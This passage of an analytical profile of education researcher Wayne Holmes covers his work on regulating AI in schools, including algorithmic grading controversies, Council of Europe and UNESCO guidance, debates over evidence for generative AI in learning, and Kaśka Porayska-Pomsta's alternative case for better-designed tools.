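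The safeguards follow from those failures. Before using such a system, a school must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people whose data it handles. It must also have a better legal basis than consent and consider whether something less intrusive would do. A Polish primary school was fined €5,000 for using fingerprints to check who had paid for lunch when it could have identified the children in other ways.

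Beyond this, Holmes and colleagues asked for regulation that addresses children's rights before any AI tool enters a classroom, and for an end to requiring children to be subjects of product research.

They also asked whether AI in schools could ever be lawful, given that some schools manage without sending pupils' data to a company. The answer surely depends on the task. A teacher can call a register in a minute, so a camera is unnecessary to take attendance, but giving thirty children immediate hints on thirty different mistakes would otherwise require thirty tutors. A Norwegian project that the five describe also suggests that the task matters. The country's data protection authority worked through the legal basis for an adaptive learning tool, starting from pupils' statutory right to an education adapted to them.

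Defenders of monitoring say that teachers watch pupils all the time. Holmes and colleagues replied that a teacher's attention is personal and temporary, whereas a company may store the data elsewhere, share it, compare the child with hundreds of thousands of others and make money from the results. This is a good argument against much commercial software, but it would not apply to a program that ran on the school's own computer and deleted everything at the end of the lesson. Even then, children who know they are being analysed may change how they behave, and the analysis may be wrong.

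They were especially wary of software that detects emotions, saying that it "crosses a privacy Rubicon", above all in proprietary systems. Holmes had worked on such software in iTalk2Learn.

The most serious cases involved grading. When the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, England's exam regulator and the International Baccalaureate both used algorithms to work out students' final grades. The grades depended partly on how earlier students at the same school had done, which favoured students at successful schools and penalised able students elsewhere. Campaigners threatened to sue the English regulator. Norway's data protection authority challenged the International Baccalaureate, and some students got higher grades, but the authority had no power to take the case further.

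Holmes and colleagues overstated this a little when they wrote that in both cases the grades came from the school's past results and not the student's own. By their own account, the International Baccalaureate also used coursework and teachers' predictions. The case for human review is still strong here, since the decisions affected university places and a student who worked hard could lose out because of earlier students' results.

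### Evidence of harm and arguments from principle

The grading cases are the report's best evidence that algorithms have harmed students. The report also cites a system for screening applicants that the University of Texas at Austin had dropped by 2020 because of its biases. None of these was a tool that pupils learned with. The Swedish and Polish fines show that schools broke the law, but not that children were harmed. In one study in the report, by contrast, 304 students at a German university rated admissions decisions by algorithm as fairer than decisions by people.

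For classroom software, the argument rests mostly on principle and uncertainty. The authors feared that AI tools might permanently affect children's thinking and emotional development, and added, "currently, we just do not know". That uncertainty is a reason to investigate, and perhaps to go slowly, but some passages read as if it were evidence of damage.

Their criticism of the companies' claims was better supported. AIED researchers had shown that various tools can work, but usually in short studies in limited settings, and independent evidence was scarce. The five named three exceptions, including ASSISTments, an American homework system. Even independent studies tended to compare lessons using a tool with ordinary lessons without one, so any gain might have come from using technology at all rather than from that product. The Catch Up trials had raised the same problem of comparison groups.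 The studies also measured only academic progress, and not pupils' mental health or the teacher's role.

Part of this scepticism came from Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who had written a 2018 report for the EU on AI and learning. The five cited Tuomi on the limits of AI in education and the risks to developing brains. In 2022, Holmes and Tuomi published a review, *State of the Art and Practice in AI in Education*, which classifies existing systems and examines the assumptions about teaching behind them. They argued that many expectations of AI rested on a misunderstanding of what it could do and too narrow a view of what education is for.

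Holmes and four colleagues proposed testing AI tools in stages before schools adopt them, as regulators require for medicines. This would address a gap in oversight, since companies could sell to schools without any accreditation. But drug trials need an agreed outcome, such as survival or blood pressure, and the five wanted evaluators to consider thinking, mental health and human rights as well as marks. They acknowledged that it was unclear how best to evaluate such systems or what should count as evidence. Without answers to these questions, a regulator could require trials but would have no clear standard for deciding which tools pass.

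## Generative AI, a Council of Europe legal instrument and a professorship (2023-2026)

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the same month the Council of Europe published its human-rights report. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. Holmes had mostly written about tools that schools buy for pupils to use. Pupils could now generate essays at home with software their school might not have chosen, tested or heard of.

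In September 2023, UNESCO published *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, which Holmes wrote with Fengchun Miao, his co-author on the 2021 guidance. Miao and Holmes asked governments to regulate generative AI and protect users' data, and asked schools and universities to check that a tool was ethically and educationally suitable before adopting it. They also proposed a minimum age of 13 for talking to a chatbot unsupervised, though this limit is hard to enforce at home.

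A month later, Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions, published Holmes's report *The Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence and Education*. The title is almost the same as that of his 2019 interview with Whizz Education. According to Education International, the report covers possible benefits as well as risks, and the role teachers and their unions could play.

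### From a report to a legal instrument

On 29 September 2023, the education ministers of the Council of Europe's member states welcomed a proposal for a legal instrument on AI in education. Such an instrument is either a binding treaty or a non-binding recommendation that states adopt through the Council. This one would apply the Framework Convention, the Council's general treaty on AI and human rights, to education. The Council then commissioned a study to "set out the case" for it, according to *Regulating the use of AI systems in education* (2024), a Council briefing for a conference that October.

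Holmes wrote the Council of Europe study *Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence systems in education* (2024) with Jen Persson and Beth Havinga, managing director of Connect EdTech. He leads the Council's expert group on AI and education, whose members contributed to the study. They include Ilkka Tuomi and all four of Holmes's co-authors from 2022. Nobody had asked for a neutral comparison, and the study is well-informed advocacy by people who had already called for regulation and were explaining why schools needed it.

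### Why schools might need their own rules

Havinga, Holmes and Persson start from the fact that children are still developing, so harm done to them may last for life. Most children also have to attend school, so they cannot refuse its software as an adult customer could. Yet developers usually train AI systems on data from adults, which may make the results unsuitable for children.

Few authorities had dealt with any of this. In a Council survey, only one in five member states said they regulated AI in education, and more than half did not answer the question. UNESCO found in 2023 that fewer than 10% of schools and universities had a policy or formal guidance on AI.

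The study's central claim is that there is "no robust independent evidence at scale" that AI in education is effective or safe. It adds that hardly any of the thousands of studies in the field look at classroom relationships or at what happens to teachers' skills.

The claim goes further than the 2022 report, in which Holmes and his colleagues named three tools that had independent evidence behind them. The sourcing is also a little circular, because the three writers support the claim that evidence is missing by citing Holmes's report for Education International and his 2021 guidance for UNESCO. They cite American and Australian publications for the related point that there is no agreed way to measure the effects of such tools.

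They found it easier to show that some products are bad or make claims that nobody has checked. Software that watches students during online exams has discriminated against some students because of their skin colour or a disability, and one supplier had a large data breach. Another company said its system could detect autism with 96% accuracy. As in 2022, the worst examples are tools that watch or judge students, and a government could restrict those without restricting software that teaches fractions.

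The three also answer the common objection that regulation would stifle innovation. They point out that the drug industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world and among the most innovative, which shows that the two can coexist. But drug companies recover the cost of trials through patents and high prices, which a small company selling maths software to primary schools can hardly do.

Their economic argument for common rules is better. A company licensed in one country could sell in all the others without paying for approval again. Almost 65% of European educational-technology companies said they had considered leaving for other markets, and according to the study, fragmented regulation is holding the industry back.

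### Does the EU AI Act already do the job?

The EU's AI Act already treats many uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems that decide admissions, assess students' level or monitor them during tests. Suppliers must meet requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The Act also bans software that infers people's emotions in schools and universities. A second set of rules might add paperwork for schools without giving anyone more protection.

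Havinga and colleagues, writing while the Act was still taking shape, thought it left several gaps:

- The ban on reading emotions has an exception for health and safety, and companies already sell monitoring software to schools as mental-health support or security.
- A product may meet the requirements when a school buys it and then change with each update.
- The Act explains how to use a high-risk system but not whether a school should use one on children at all.
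- One tool may be risky for some pupils and necessary for others. Eye-tracking lets some disabled pupils use a computer, but a company could also use it to profile a whole class.

The point about updates is weaker now that the final Act requires organisations to monitor the high-risk systems they use, and requires a supplier that substantially changes such a system to have it assessed again. The eye-tracking example is a problem for the paper's own argument. If the right answer depends on the pupil, a text covering 46 countries cannot settle it in advance either, and the school will still have to decide.

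They also overreach when they say that many adaptive tools, by comparing pupils' behaviour and results, carry out the "social scoring" that the Act prohibits. The study's definition is loose enough to include a teacher who ranks the class after a spelling test. The Act is aimed at scores that lead to unjustified treatment or affect people in unrelated parts of life.

Their stronger argument is that 19 of the Council's 46 members, including the United Kingdom, are outside the EU. The Framework Convention could apply to those countries, and the EU has ratified it (CADE, *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*). But the convention mentions education only in connection with training AI engineers.

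A law can protect pupils without mentioning them. General data-protection law was enough in the Swedish facial-recognition case, but not in the dispute over International Baccalaureate grades. This is a fair argument for rules on what general law handles badly, such as a pupil's right to refuse a tool, what schools must check before buying one, and where families can complain, but a weaker argument for regulating the whole field from scratch.

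### What the instrument would contain, and where it stands

The Council's policy brief, also called *Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence systems in education*, compares three options. Voluntary guidelines are quick and flexible, but nobody can enforce them. National laws can suit each country's schools, though companies operate across borders and may settle wherever the rules are weakest. The brief recommends a binding international instrument, while conceding that it would take time, need broad agreement and meet political resistance in some places. It would have six main aims:

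1. Protect children's rights, including privacy and freedom of thought.
2. Make developers and schools disclose how a system works and what data it uses, with independent audits.
3. Set standards for buying AI products and make clear who is responsible for harm.
4. Protect critical thinking, pupils' autonomy and education's role in democracy.
5. Make systems accessible to disabled pupils and speakers of minority languages.
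6. Give governments, schools, companies, civil society and students a share in oversight.

Most of these are still aims rather than rules a court could apply. The Council is working on a separate European framework for evaluating educational technology, which may provide the standard of evidence that the 2022 report did not specify.

Work on the legal instrument has now passed from Holmes's expert group to a formal committee of 15 members appointed by governments. The committee first met in January 2026 and elected Daniela Hau of Luxembourg as its chair, according to the Council of Europe's *First Meeting of the Committee of Experts on AI and Education* (2026). The main drafter is the lawyer Mark Leiser, according to the Riga Graduate School of Law's *RGSL experts contribute to Council of Europe work on regulating AI*. Leiser wants safeguards that leave "room for responsible innovation".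 Holmes's group helped to make the case for the instrument, but governments will decide what comes of it. Biographies that describe the group as developing the instrument, or even "legislation", are out of date or overstate its role.

The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) originally gave the committee until 31 December 2026 to propose a draft instrument. In March 2026 its parent committee approved a revised plan, with final outputs expected in November 2027 (Council of Europe, *Abridged report of the 9th plenary meeting*, 2026). So no instrument was in force in early December 2026, and member states had yet to decide whether it would be binding. Education ministers were due to meet in Podgorica on 3 and 4 December to agree their priorities for 2027-30 (Council of Europe, *Empowering educators for a democratic Europe in the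 digital age*, 2026).

In September 2026 the Committee of Ministers did adopt a related text, a non-binding recommendation on AI literacy, which the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026) identifies as CM/Rec(2026)12. The Council of Europe says its 22 guiding principles give particular weight to the "human dimension" of AI, such as dignity, privacy and autonomy. Holmes and his co-authors had complained in 2022 that courses on AI taught the technology and left the human dimension until last.

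### Professor, UNESCO Chair and UN adviser

UCL seems to have promoted Holmes to full professor between late 2023 and mid-2025. His Education International biography, which mentions the 2023 UNESCO guidance, still lists him as an associate professor. The agenda for the Council's October 2024 conference, where he presented the study, lists him as "Professor" (Council of Europe), but conference organisers often use that title loosely. By July 2025, BERA listed him as full Professor of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education.

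He also holds the UNESCO Chair in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Education at the research centre in Slovenia where he was already a senior researcher. The chair is listed on a European Commission page from May 2026 but not in his BERA profile, so he probably took it up after the profile was written.

Holmes advises the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education, an independent expert who reports to the UN on how well states uphold that right. BERA also lists him as a member of an expert group for the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and as an adviser to the education ministries of Cyprus, Portugal and the UK.

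### What he thinks now

In an interview summarised in the European Commission's *Generative AI in education needs media literacy and critical thinking* (2026), Holmes said that schools ask how to use generative AI before asking whether, when and on what terms to use it.

In Holmes's view, generative AI differs from a calculator or an interactive whiteboard because it seems human. A chatbot's confident, conversational manner encourages people, especially new users, to trust it too much. He wants pupils to learn why a plausible answer can still be wrong, and to check the answers they get. He considers this more important than learning to write good prompts.

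Holmes worries most about pupils who rely on AI for core learning tasks, because of what this may do to their habits and confidence over time. This concern is likely to outlast the concern about over-trust. As chatbots improve, they make fewer mistakes, so trusting them becomes more reasonable, but they also give pupils less reason to do the work themselves.

Holmes also argues that nobody can call a tool effective without saying what education is for. He borrows three purposes from the philosopher Gert Biesta: gaining knowledge and credentials, learning to live with others, and becoming oneself. Discussions of AI tend to focus on the first, in the form of grades and efficiency. He has a point, but a tool that helps with the first purpose may also help with the others. A child who finally understands fractions, for example, may become more confident and more willing to speak up in class.

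Holmes fears that well-off communities will keep their human teachers while others get automated substitutes. EU education ministers were more hopeful in conclusions reported in Digital Watch's *Council of the EU pushes for human-centred AI in education systems*. They thought AI could support disadvantaged learners and reduce teachers' paperwork, but also warned of over-reliance and wider digital inequalities. Who is right depends partly on budgets, since a ministry could use the same software to help teachers or to justify not hiring them.

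Holmes rejects the claim about paperwork. In an undated talk at a school in Spain, reported in Valencia International's *Wayne Holmes*, he said that AI moves teachers' time from one task to another and "doesn't actually save them time". He also said that teachers may lose their skills if their job is reduced to switching on computers and keeping order. He said pupils should use AI critically and people should stay in charge, comparing this arrangement to a centaur with a human head and an AI body.

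He also said in Spain that companies avoid studying their products for fear of what they might find. The article gives no example, though this may be true of some companies. As in 2019, he praised a Chinese platform that connects pupils with human teachers, apparently without citing a trial of it either. He seems to ask for less proof when a tool keeps a person involved in the teaching. The Catch Up trials give him some reason to, but they do not show that a few minutes with an online tutor would help.

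### How thin is the evidence?

In May 2026 Holmes still held that there was too little evidence to call many classroom uses of generative AI effective. Four months later, the European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) was more definite, reporting that experiments link generative AI to better learning when students engage with the output and add their own understanding. Students who take the output at face value can learn less. The Commission adds that PISA 2025, the latest round of the international survey of 15-year-olds, confirms this.

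The PISA figures call for some caution because able and motivated pupils are more likely to question a chatbot and would probably do better anyway. PISA surveys each pupil only once, so it cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the pupil's ability and motivation. A randomised experiment could, for instance by giving some pupils hints and others complete answers and then testing everyone without the chatbot. Holmes and his co-authors similarly inferred too much from a correlation in the 2024 study, when they used an earlier PISA link between pupils' results and their connection with teachers to argue that learning must be social.

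The Commission's finding supports Holmes on over-reliance. It fits less well with his general scepticism, because it suggests that generative AI can help pupils learn under conditions that teachers can influence. If so, "We do not know whether it works" is too blunt, and it is more useful to ask how to get pupils to use it well. His narrower complaint still holds, because a gain in learning outcomes does not show whether the study was independent, whether the gain lasts, or what happened to the pupils' confidence and friendships meanwhile.

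### Porayska-Pomsta's case for designing better tools

Kaśka Porayska-Pomsta, who edited the 2022 ethics book with Holmes, shares many of his concerns but draws a different conclusion. In *A Manifesto for a Pro-Actively Responsible AI in Education*, Porayska-Pomsta (2023) argues that AIED researchers have done valuable work but left companies and politicians to decide what becomes of it.

Porayska-Pomsta's best example is the open learner model, which shows pupils the record a tutoring system holds on them and may let them question or correct it. AIED researchers have built and tested such systems since the 1990s. She noted with some frustration that the computer scientist Stuart Russell received wide attention in 2019 for proposing AI whose objectives people could inspect and negotiate, as if nobody had tried anything like it.

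This bears directly on the 2022 complaint by Holmes and his colleagues that commercial products lack transparency. The history of open learner models suggests that the obstacle is not mainly technical. A law requiring this kind of openness would oblige companies to provide something researchers already know a good deal about building.

Porayska-Pomsta is also critical of her own field. At its 2022 conference, some researchers dismissed worries about lifelong surveillance as "over-zealous ethics mongering" and thought that good aims, ethics approval and participants' consent were enough. She replies that tools are often used outside the laboratory for purposes their designers never intended. In a five-point manifesto, she urges researchers to share the field's knowledge and use it to challenge others, study AI's wider effects on people, hold the industry to account, look for harm behind good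 intentions, and do more for learners whom mainstream schooling serves badly.

The last of these raises a problem for the comparison with medicine that Holmes and his co-authors rely on. Porayska-Pomsta objects that many AIED systems already "diagnose" pupils like patients, measuring them against a typical learner and then correcting the difference. Autistic pupils vary so much that a study of 40 counts as large, and what helps one may not help another. A drug-style trial reports an average, so a tool could pass because it works for typical pupils but fail an autistic child, or fail the trial even though it would help that child. She would add close qualitative study of individual learners, which AIED journals and conferences tend to undervalue.

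Her programme has its own gap, which is that it gives researchers no power to enforce anything. They can publish audits and examples of good practice, but they cannot make a company read them or a ministry stop buying a bad product. For that they would need something like the instrument Leiser is now drafting.
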